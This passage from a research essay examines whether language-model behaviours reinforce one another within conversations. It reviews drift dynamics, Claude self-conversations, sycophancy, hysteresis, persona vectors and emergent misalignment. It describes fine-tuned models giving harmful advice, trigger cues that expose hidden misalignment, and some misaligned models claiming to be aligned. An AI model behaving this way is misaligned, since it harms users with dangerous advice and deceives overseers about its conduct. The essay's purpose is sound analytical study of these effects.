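Dongre and colleagues describe the change from one turn to the next as

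$$D_{t+1}=D_t+g(D_t)+\eta_t-\delta_t,$$

where g is a systematic tendency, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. To estimate the level at which the divergence settles, they replaced everything except the noise with a straight line, a + bD. The expected change is zero when D equals −a/b, which is the fixed point. For Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so the fixed point was 14.8.

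Independent noise also produces a slope b close to −1, so the negative slope may not reflect a force that pulls the model back, which is how the paper interprets it. According to the fitted line, a fraction 1 + b of any deviation from the fixed point remains on the next turn. Half of the deviation remains if b is −0.5, but none remains if b is −1, so each turn is a fresh draw around the same average and nothing has to pull the model back. The slopes for Llama-3.1-70B were −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44, which would make deviations change sign and grow by 44 percent each turn, so the fitted equation has no stable level.

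The effect of reminders on the fixed point was also less consistent than the paper claims. With reminders, the estimated fixed point fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B. The paper gives two sets of average divergences with and without reminders, and does not explain why the values in the second set are less than a tenth of those in the first.

Even a perfect fit would reveal little about links between behaviors. Tone, length and number of bullet points could each return to their own usual level without affecting the others, and their combined divergence would still settle. The divergence would also stay level if a model wrote in a different style from GPT-4.1 throughout. A standing instruction could have the same effect, as could an inferred character that has become nearly certain. To find links, a researcher would have to disturb one behavior,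 such as tone, and check whether another, such as length, changes on later turns.

### Which conversations move a model away from its usual character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked a measure of internal activity that is high when a model answers as its usual assistant and low when it plays a character such as a ghost or a bard. They tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. They ran 100 conversations for each kind of topic.

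All three models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Emotional confessions and questions about the model's own experience tended to move the models away, while technical questions and requests for practical advice kept them in place.

The meaning of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on this scale, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If each message pushed the model a little further from its previous position, the message should have predicted the movement well. The result suggests that models mostly respond to the current message and carry over little from earlier turns, which counts against strong hysteresis. But the simulated users were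 reacting to the model, so their latest message also reflected what had come before. A cleaner test would be to send the same question about cooking after a therapy-like conversation and after one about code.

Lu and colleagues also report one conversation in which they told Qwen to play a broker who trades in inside information, and its measured position fell below the assistant's normal range. Ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, gradually returned it to that range. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

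Without such role-play, the models gave harmful answers to at most 4.5 percent of harmful questions in a separate test, so the measure had recovered more fully than the behavior. The remaining willingness to help could come entirely from the instruction to play the broker, which was still in the context, so it is not necessarily hysteresis.

In other examples, the models did not return to their usual behavior. Qwen gave increasingly uncritical support to a user who believed he was discovering a new theory of AI consciousness, even after he mentioned that his family was worried. But he kept pressing the same ideas, so the trigger remained present throughout.

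### Conversations between two copies of Claude

When two copies of the same model talk to each other, each reply becomes the other copy's next message, and a small tendency can grow as the conversation continues. Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 in this way for its May 2025 report on the model, with minimal instructions such as "You have complete freedom."

In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation across 200 conversations of 30 turns. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations converge toward, and said it had not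 intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 percent of automated safety tests, including some that gave the model a harmful task. However, when the copies could end the conversation, they ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not reached the spiritual phase. That phase may therefore depend on the copies having to keep talking after they run out of things to discuss.

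Anthropic repeated the experiment in April 2026 with several models and 200 conversations for each. Conversations ended in spiritual bliss 32 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.1 and never for models from the 4.5 generation onward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 most often ended up exchanging single emoji, in 66 and 57 percent of conversations respectively. 55 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish.

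These differences show that the end state depends on how Anthropic trained each model. They are weaker evidence that one model has several stable states. A single model's conversations ended differently, but they began with different wordings of the instruction, which may have caused the different endings. Running many conversations with the same wording would help settle this.

Nobody seems to have established why the spiritual themes appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the conversations to a game of Chinese whispers with AI-generated images, in which the final picture is a monstrous caricature. A slight bias can accumulate in such a chain. If each reply were 5 percent more enthusiastic than the message before it, enthusiasm would more than quadruple in 30 replies. A human user would usually interrupt the buildup by asking about something else.

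Lu and colleagues' results suggest another part of the explanation. If questions about its own experience move a model away from its assistant character, two copies that keep asking each other such questions will both stay away from that character. This could happen even if each copy responded only to the latest message. The progression from consciousness to gratitude to spirituality looks like one behavior activating the next, as the network theory would predict, but it could equally come from an inference that the speakers are mystics, or from two models that both respond strongly to the same topic.

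### Repetition

The simplest rival explanation is that each use of a phrase makes it more likely to recur, regardless of its meaning. Suppose a closing phrase, whether a spiritual greeting or "best regards," starts with a probability of 10 percent, and each use doubles its odds. Its probability then rises to 18 percent after one use and 88 percent after six.

Repetition can produce most of the signs of a strongly connected personality network. Different runs can settle on different phrases, depending on which phrase becomes common early. The phrase becomes dominant quite suddenly and persists after whatever first prompted it is gone. A graph of how often spiritual words occur would therefore look much the same whether a set of attitudes or a few repeated phrases kept those words in use.

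At least some conversations between copies of Claude ended in plain repetition. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5 percent of Claude Opus 4's 200 conversations, but one of them contained it 2,725 times. The average across all 200 was 15, so that single conversation accounted for about nine-tenths of the spirals.

Repetition explains only part of the drift. Anthropic also had a user repeatedly send Claude Mythos Preview only the word "hi." Because the user's messages never changed, any change in the replies had to come from the growing context or from chance. The model remarked on the pattern for about seven turns. It then invented stories, jokes or newsletters and made them more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, before its replies shrank to one or two emoji or another "hi." The end looks like a repetition loop, but the long middle does not, because the model kept adding new characters and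 events.

### Does agreement build up?

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, could also reinforce itself if each agreeable reply made the next one more likely. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between GPT 4.1 Mini and 38 students, who asked an average of 90 questions each. They then asked five models for advice, with and without this history, about ten personal conflicts from an online forum. Forum members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in all ten, and the study counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even suggest this.

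Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30 percent of the time without context. Adding the students' conversations raised its rate by 12 percentage points, while adding a short student profile and an instruction to personalize the answer raised it by 45. For Claude Sonnet 4, the increases were 2 and 33 points. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

Agreeable replies that sustain one another can't easily explain this pattern. The profiles had a larger effect than the conversations in three of the five models, even though the profiles only summarized facts about the user and the conversations contained the chatbot's earlier replies. The instruction to personalize may account for much of the pattern. Llama 4 Scout was an exception. It rose by 25 points after the conversations and did not change significantly after the profiles. But it also rose by 15 points after unrelated conversations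 with nothing about the student, so part of its increase may come from having a long context of any kind. Jain and colleagues also excluded many of Llama's contexts because they made its answers nonsensical.

The study compares answers with and without a history, so it doesn't show whether sycophancy grows from turn to turn. Testing this would require asking for the same advice after 10, 20 and 50 exchanges, with some of the agreeable replies replaced by critical ones.

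### Whether a state outlasts its trigger

At least one study, *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), has tested hysteresis directly. A user argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with growing insistence, then withdrew the claim. The study tested seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on each of two sets of 500 questions. It measured hysteresis as the probability of the wrong answer after the withdrawal minus its probability in a conversation without pressure.

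For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this difference was 50 percentage points on one set of questions and 63 on the other, even after the user asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure. The larger Qwen2.5-14B recovered almost completely on questions about common misconceptions but kept a difference of 27 points on harder academic questions.

An apology from the user, a stronger instruction and a request to check the answer each restored normal behavior in only 2 or 3 of the 14 combinations. Replacing the history with a neutral summary restored it in 11, and deleting the pressure restored it in all 14. Control conditions ruled out conversation length and a preference for the old answer's letter as explanations.

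Shnaidman calls the remaining effect hysteresis, but unlike in the example of the friend who moves away, the trigger was still present, because the user's false claims remained in the context. When Shnaidman removed the messages with pressure step by step, behavior improved gradually and became normal only when the last of them was gone. That suggests the messages themselves caused the effect, rather than a state that sustained itself without them. The test also followed only one answer, so it could not have detected several behaviors supporting one another.

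Other recent work measures persistence in more varied settings. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) estimated how strongly a model's behavior on one turn predicts the same behavior on the next. Refusals carried over most and false statements least, and the carryover disappeared in incoherent conversations. However, consecutive questions in a coherent conversation are often similar, and a model can answer similar questions similarly even if the first answer does not influence the second. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) offers a way to test whether a requirement still shapes a model's output after the user withdraws it. It counts a relapse only when the model acts on the old requirement, not when it merely mentions it.

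Hysteresis can also come from the software around a model. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026), software kept a slowly changing numerical record of an agent's mood. The more slowly the record changed, the more hysteresis appeared, and a version without the record had none by construction. This shows that developers can build in persistence, but not that language models have it on their own.

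If a language model has no stored notes or other record of the conversation, deleting the context resets it completely, so a stable state that develops during the conversation must depend on the text. Researchers can edit the text to find out which part sustains the state. People can't be reset this way, because their memories, friends and reputations preserve the effects of what they have done.

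None of these studies reports editing the conversation history in the ways that would be most informative about links between behaviors. A researcher could stop a conversation between copies of Claude at turn 20, paraphrase every earlier message in plain language without emoji or repeated phrases, and let the copies continue. If the spiritual themes faded, repeated wording had probably sustained them. If they continued, the content or an inferred character would be a better explanation. In a conversation with a rude user, the researcher could delete the rude messages and keep the model's cold replies, or keep the rude messages and replace the replies with neutral ones. There would be hysteresis in the sense that the network theory requires only if the coldness persisted after the rude messages were deleted.

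## Whether the spread passes through a shared internal representation

Editing a conversation shows which parts of the text a behavior depends on, but not what happens inside the model between an earlier act and a later one. To study that, researchers can record the model's internal activity, change part of it and run the model again, which psychologists cannot do with a person's extraversion. If a hidden cause connects related behaviors, researchers should be able to find it and switch it off.

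### Directions, steering and ablation

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that later layers use and modify. The list usually contains thousands of numbers. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in the space of possible activations.

To find a direction for a trait, researchers average the activations for answers that show the trait, do the same for answers that don't, and subtract one average from the other. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applied this method to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored less.

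If h is an activation and v is a direction scaled to length 1, the product h·v measures how far the activation points in that direction. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{steered}}=h+\alpha v,\qquad h_{\text{ablated}}=h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction for warmth were (1, 0). Steering with an α of 2 would give (5, 4), and ablation would give (0, 4).

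### The mediation test

If an apology makes reassurance more likely by first changing the model's internal representation of warmth, that representation mediates the effect. Blocking the change in the representation should then remove the increase in reassurance, whereas the increase should remain if the apology affects reassurance by another route.

Suppose a model reassures the user 20 percent of the time after a neutral reply and 50 percent of the time after an apology. A researcher reruns both conversations while holding the activation along the warmth direction at its value after the neutral reply. If the rates are now 20 and 24 percent, the apology raises reassurance by 4 points instead of 30, so the other 26 points pass through the direction. If the rates are still 20 and 50 percent, none of the effect passes through the direction.

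Holding the direction at its usual value is safer than ablating it, because ablation might push reassurance close to zero in both conversations. The gap would then disappear whether or not the apology had acted through warmth. The researcher should also hold a random direction in the same way, to check that the result doesn't come from general damage to the model.

However, testing one pair of behaviors is not enough to show that the representation is shared. Everything a language model does with earlier text passes through its activations, so even a direct link from apologies to reassurance would leave a trace that researchers could find and block. Blocking a shared representation would remove the spread between many pairs. If every pair needed its own direction in the activations, the direct-link account would be right.

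Nobody appears to have published this test for spread within a conversation. In the closest experiment, Bigelow and colleagues combined earlier answers in the context with steering toward the same character. Steering shifted the whole S-shaped curve, so the model needed fewer examples before its behavior changed. In their formula, the two influences add in the log odds. With a starting tendency of −4, an effect of 0.5 per answer and a discount of 0.5, the model needs 64 answers to reach a probability of one half. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 16.

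Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as changing how probable the character seems at the outset, and the examples as evidence for that character. The effects of steering and the examples add, which fits this interpretation but doesn't show that the examples work through the steered direction. In the Ising model, the effects of a friend's encouragement and an active neighbor also add, although neither acts through the other.

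### Prompts and persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) computed directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, which they called persona vectors. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as comparing a model's activations under instructions to be evil with those under instructions to be kind. According to *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of how models absorb traits from fiction, persona vectors both track and control the changes that prompts and further training cause. *Neural Transparency* (2025) found a roughly linear relation between the trait level written into a prompt, from 1 to 5, and the model's score on the corresponding vector.

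A prompt can move a model's activations along a persona vector, and steering the activations along that vector changes the model's behavior. Together, these findings leave open whether the prompt changes behavior through the vector. Similarly, coffee raises people's heart rate, and a drug that raises heart rate might make them anxious, but coffee could still cause anxiety mainly by another route. Even if the activations' position along the vector after a prompt predicted the next answer perfectly, the prompt might be changing the position and the answer separately.

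*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that triggers learned in training and prompts that fit a character activate the same internal representation. This is close to the inferred-character account, but the paper describes its evidence from persona vectors as correlational.

### Broad effects of narrow training

Most experiments that block a representation concern training. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Because such experiments change the weights, they can show whether one representation controls many behaviors, but not whether something the model does earlier in a conversation can change that representation.

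In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for a shared representation in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large set. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in models trained on bad advice. They then steered GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behavior.

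The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", was most active in text where morally dubious characters speak. Steering toward it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the trained models. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Wang and colleagues chose the features for their effect on misalignment, so some success was inevitable, but a feature that works across models trained on car repairs, health and law is still good evidence of a shared internal representation.

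They propose that training on bad advice strengthens the characters from pretraining that are likely to give it, and that these characters also do other bad things. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

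However, the ten features in GPT-4o had different effects. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Models trained on different data also misbehaved in different ways, and none of their patterns matched the effect of a single feature. One hidden cause with a fixed effect on each behavior would not produce these differences.

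### What happens when researchers block it

Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different kinds of harmful advice develop nearly the same misalignment direction. The cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was mostly above 0.8. A direction from one model could also suppress misalignment in another. If this held generally, it would be strong evidence that a single representation underlies all the harmful behaviors.

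Li and colleagues found that misalignment doesn't spread through a shared internal representation for all training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model more than tripled it. Format seems to be part of the reason, since training on the same content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by about half on average.

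*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) also found that a model's own direction mattered and that one from a differently trained model did not. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, blocked attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, instead of a direction. They studied three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, each trained on different harmful advice. In each version, they ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the activations toward misalignment, then replaced the output of the top five with what the original model would have produced.

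| Training data and study | Misaligned before | After blocking | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (Li and colleagues) | 4.5% | 1.3% | 15.3% with the insecure-code direction removed |
| Medical (*Transplanting*) | about 21% | about 10% | about 22% with a random direction removed |
| Medical (Haseeb and Tahir) | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% with random heads replaced |
| Finance (Haseeb and Tahir) | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% with random heads replaced |
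| Sports (Haseeb and Tahir) | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% with random heads replaced |

Blocking these representations removed between two-fifths and three-quarters of the misalignment, so they account for much of it but never all of it. Three of the five heads were the same in all three of Haseeb and Tahir's models. Transplanting the output of those three heads from one model into another restored between 59 and 119 percent of the heads' original effect on which answers the model preferred. However, the models came from the same original model, and the test used only nine questions.

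Their method would suit the missing experiment. A researcher could let a model read an apology, replace the outputs of selected heads with those produced after a neutral reply, and check whether the model still became more reassuring.

Until somebody does this, it is unclear how far the training results apply to conversations. Li and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with models that lacked this training but had eight examples of evil answers in the context. In the trained models, answers were less evil the further the question's activation lay from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. With examples in the context, the correlation was +0.43. Li and colleagues conclude that the two effects differ fundamentally. That may be right, but the examples were answers to general questions and contained no code. If both correlations used distance from the insecure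 code, as seems to be the case, there was little reason to expect the same pattern.

### One character or several

Several findings suggest that harmful training changes a model less consistently than it would if a harmful character controlled everything the model does. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, but others behaved harmfully while identifying as aligned AI systems. A harmful character could explain both patterns, since it might either admit its misalignment or lie about it, but the mismatch in the second group may also mean that behavior and self-description depend on different representations.

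In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful training damages the representations that keep characters apart. They had models answer questionnaires in the roles of various people. After harmful training, the answers were more extreme and less stable, and the activations for different roles varied along fewer dimensions. Emergent misalignment would then be partly a loss of distinctions between characters. A villain character could also become stronger at the same time, and it is hard to tell the two effects apart by counting harmful answers.

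The effect also depends on details of the training data that shouldn't matter if the model is taking on a character. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment usually transferred best when the test used the same kind of task as the training, such as tutoring, and that a change of subject mattered less. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that both misalignment and recovery from it were highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the data, and suggests that some of the effect may be an artifact.

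### Cues that switch the behavior on

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) showed that a model's broad misalignment can stay hidden until the context resembles its training data. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 percent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

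Insecure code had a larger effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them on general questions. Even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time. The rate was 25.0 percent when the model was instructed to format its answer as Python code. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1 percent without the instruction and 43.3 percent with it.

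Ordinary tests can miss misalignment that appears when a prompt resembles the training data. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to make a misaligned GPT-4o behave well again. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 helpful conversations but could still bring out the misalignment with cues from the insecure code. They also qualified the finding that training on insecure code does no broad harm if the user asked for it. GPT-4.1 trained on such requests misbehaved when a prompt said the task was for educational purposes, as the training prompts had.

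The pattern resembles the if-then responses that Mischel and Shoda described. In network terms, the fishing trip is a situation that activates one component, which then activates others. But the cue comes from the user, and the model's earlier acts play no part. An inferred character that appears only in certain settings would produce the same rates.

### Habits learned from characters in stories

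*Story Imprinting* (September 2026) comes closer to showing what connects one behavior with another. In its first experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people seeking advice and the helpers who give it. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and begins to slip harmful advice into friendly answers. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of ordinary conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite.

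To test which characters a model learns from, the researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories about polite and dismissive helpers. When told not to do something, the polite helpers started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. Other versions swapped the animals. In ordinary conversations, the model showed the polite helper's habit about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive helper's about 10 percent. When instructions made the model dismissive, it showed the dismissive helper's habit more often than the polite helper's.

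A dismissive manner led the model to mention crows, or bees in the swapped version, though the manner and the animal are unrelated. The same happened in a purely pretrained model, where example dialogues set the manner. This is close to the proposed experiment with chatbots that have two unrelated habits, but it doesn't quite settle whether the spread passes through a shared internal representation. The stories showed the manner and the animal together, so the model could have learned a direct link between them.

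A further experiment is harder to explain with direct links. The stories were the same except that some helpers had mugs or sweatshirts from elite universities and others had them from less famous ones. Each group had its own odd habit. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite group's habit 49.6 percent of the time and the other group's habit 21.7 percent of the time. The test conversations were about everyday topics and contained no university mugs or sweatshirts that could trigger a habit through a direct link. The model seems to represent the assistant as more like a Yale graduate than a graduate of a lesser-known university, and habits pass more easily between characters that it represents as similar.

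According to the study, this complicates Marks and colleagues' view that training selects among characters the model already knows. No familiar character talks about bees when told not to do something. Training apparently attached a new habit to a type of character, and the habit then appeared whenever the model's internal state was similar enough. In that case, the characters are more like collections of habits the model has learned together than like fixed traits.

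### Steering personality across situations

In *From Representations to Behaviors* (July 2026), Zhang, Wang and Su tested whether a single feature can change a personality trait across many situations. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that reasons before answering. For each of the Big Five traits, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situations, one high in the trait and one low, and looked for features active for only one kind. They then steered the model with the selected feature while it advised users in a separate set of situations. The table shows how often the model chose advice high in the trait.

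| Trait | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

The changes were clear for extraversion and neuroticism, and almost absent for openness. At least 94 percent of the answers remained usable. By contrast, a mean-difference direction had seemed to raise neuroticism to 93 percent, but only 14 percent of those answers were coherent enough to count.

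Steering extraversion up also improved the model's scores on tasks that required expressive skill or taking another person's perspective, and lowered them on tasks that required attention to detail. Zhang and colleagues found similar mixtures of benefits and drawbacks for the other traits, and they mostly match findings about people. A single internal change can thus affect many behaviors in different directions, as a latent trait with positive and negative loadings would. But the researchers set the feature themselves, so the study doesn't show that a model's own chatty reply would activate it, as spread within a conversation would require.

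### Whether steering finds the usual cause

Strong steering along a direction can change a behavior even if that direction is not what normally causes it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that its steering vectors for simple tasks were much larger than the natural changes in activations. In a Llama model, only the vector for the intended task had a large effect (0.82 on a normalized scale), while vectors for other tasks had little or none. In a Qwen model, however, three of the other vectors worked slightly better (0.61 to 0.67) than the intended one (0.54).

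Blocking is better evidence than steering because it tests whether the model needs a representation it already has. Haseeb and Tahir's replacements also avoid excessively large changes, because the original model would have produced the same values. The objection is therefore strong against persona vectors that researchers have only used for steering, and weaker against the results in the table of blocking experiments.

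Several directions may also carry the same effect. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained steering vectors for the same behavior from different random starting points, and the vectors had little in common. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues' finding that a model penalized for using one trait direction during training learned to represent the trait along others. In its own experiments, removing the relevant directions completely worked better, and the behavior did not return in a second round of training.

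If three directions each carried a third of a 30-point rise, blocking one would leave 20 points, which could look like evidence for direct links. The researcher could block more directions, but blocking enough of them will eventually remove any rise, so the number needed matters. The representation is shared if two or three directions account for the spread between dozens of pairs of behaviors, but the links are probably separate if the number of directions keeps growing with the number of pairs.

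### A shared representation as a hub

If blocking one representation removed nearly all the spread, the mediation test would refute the view that behaviors in a conversation are connected only by direct links. It would not support the latent trait of traditional personality psychology, though, because a latent trait causes behaviors but isn't caused by them. In the language model, the earlier apology changes the representation, which then affects later behaviors.

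A personality network can include a shared internal representation as a component. A component needs its own causes and effects, and a representation of warmth has both, since earlier acts change it and it changes later ones. It would be a very central component through which the others are connected, similar to the needs and comparators that Denissen and colleagues wanted to add to the theory in 2012. Including it stretches the original definition of a component, because a representation of who is speaking is not obviously a thought, a feeling or a behavior.

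Inference between two characters made the spread a product of two factors, one for each behavior. A hub does the same, and any direct link adds to it. If behavior i raises the hub by uᵢ, each unit of the hub raises behavior j by vⱼ, and dᵢⱼ is the direct link between them, then for small changes

$$\text{spread from } i \text{ to } j = u_i v_j + d_{ij}.$$

Suppose an apology raises the hub by 0.6 units, and each unit raises reassurance by 50 percentage points. The hub then accounts for a rise of 30 points. If the apology raises reassurance by 40 points in total, the other 10 come from a direct link and should remain when the researcher blocks the hub.

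There could be more than one hub, and hubs could affect each other. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a model toward sadness as it read a story also changed how strongly it attributed anger. Sadness and anger are components in the theory's ordinary sense, and this result could reflect either a connection between them inside the model or just an overlap between their directions. If the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of 2 toward sadness is also a push of 1 toward anger, even if neither affects the other.

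For behaviors to sustain one another through a hub, the hub also has to stay active. The study of steering on simple tasks found no evidence that a brief early push turns into a state that maintains itself. In a conversation, the loop could instead run through the text, with the hub producing a warm reply and that reply reactivating the hub. A researcher could test this by steering a model toward warmth for a single reply, then comparing the replies that follow when the warm reply is kept and when it is replaced with a neutral one. If the later replies were warm only when the warm reply was kept, the warmth would be persisting through the text.

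A hub and an inferred character may be two descriptions of the same representation. They differ if the hub responds equally to any warm text, whoever wrote it. Measuring the hub directly would make this easier to test than counting later answers, particularly for rare behaviors. In Wang and colleagues' study, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, even though behavioral tests detected no misalignment at that level.
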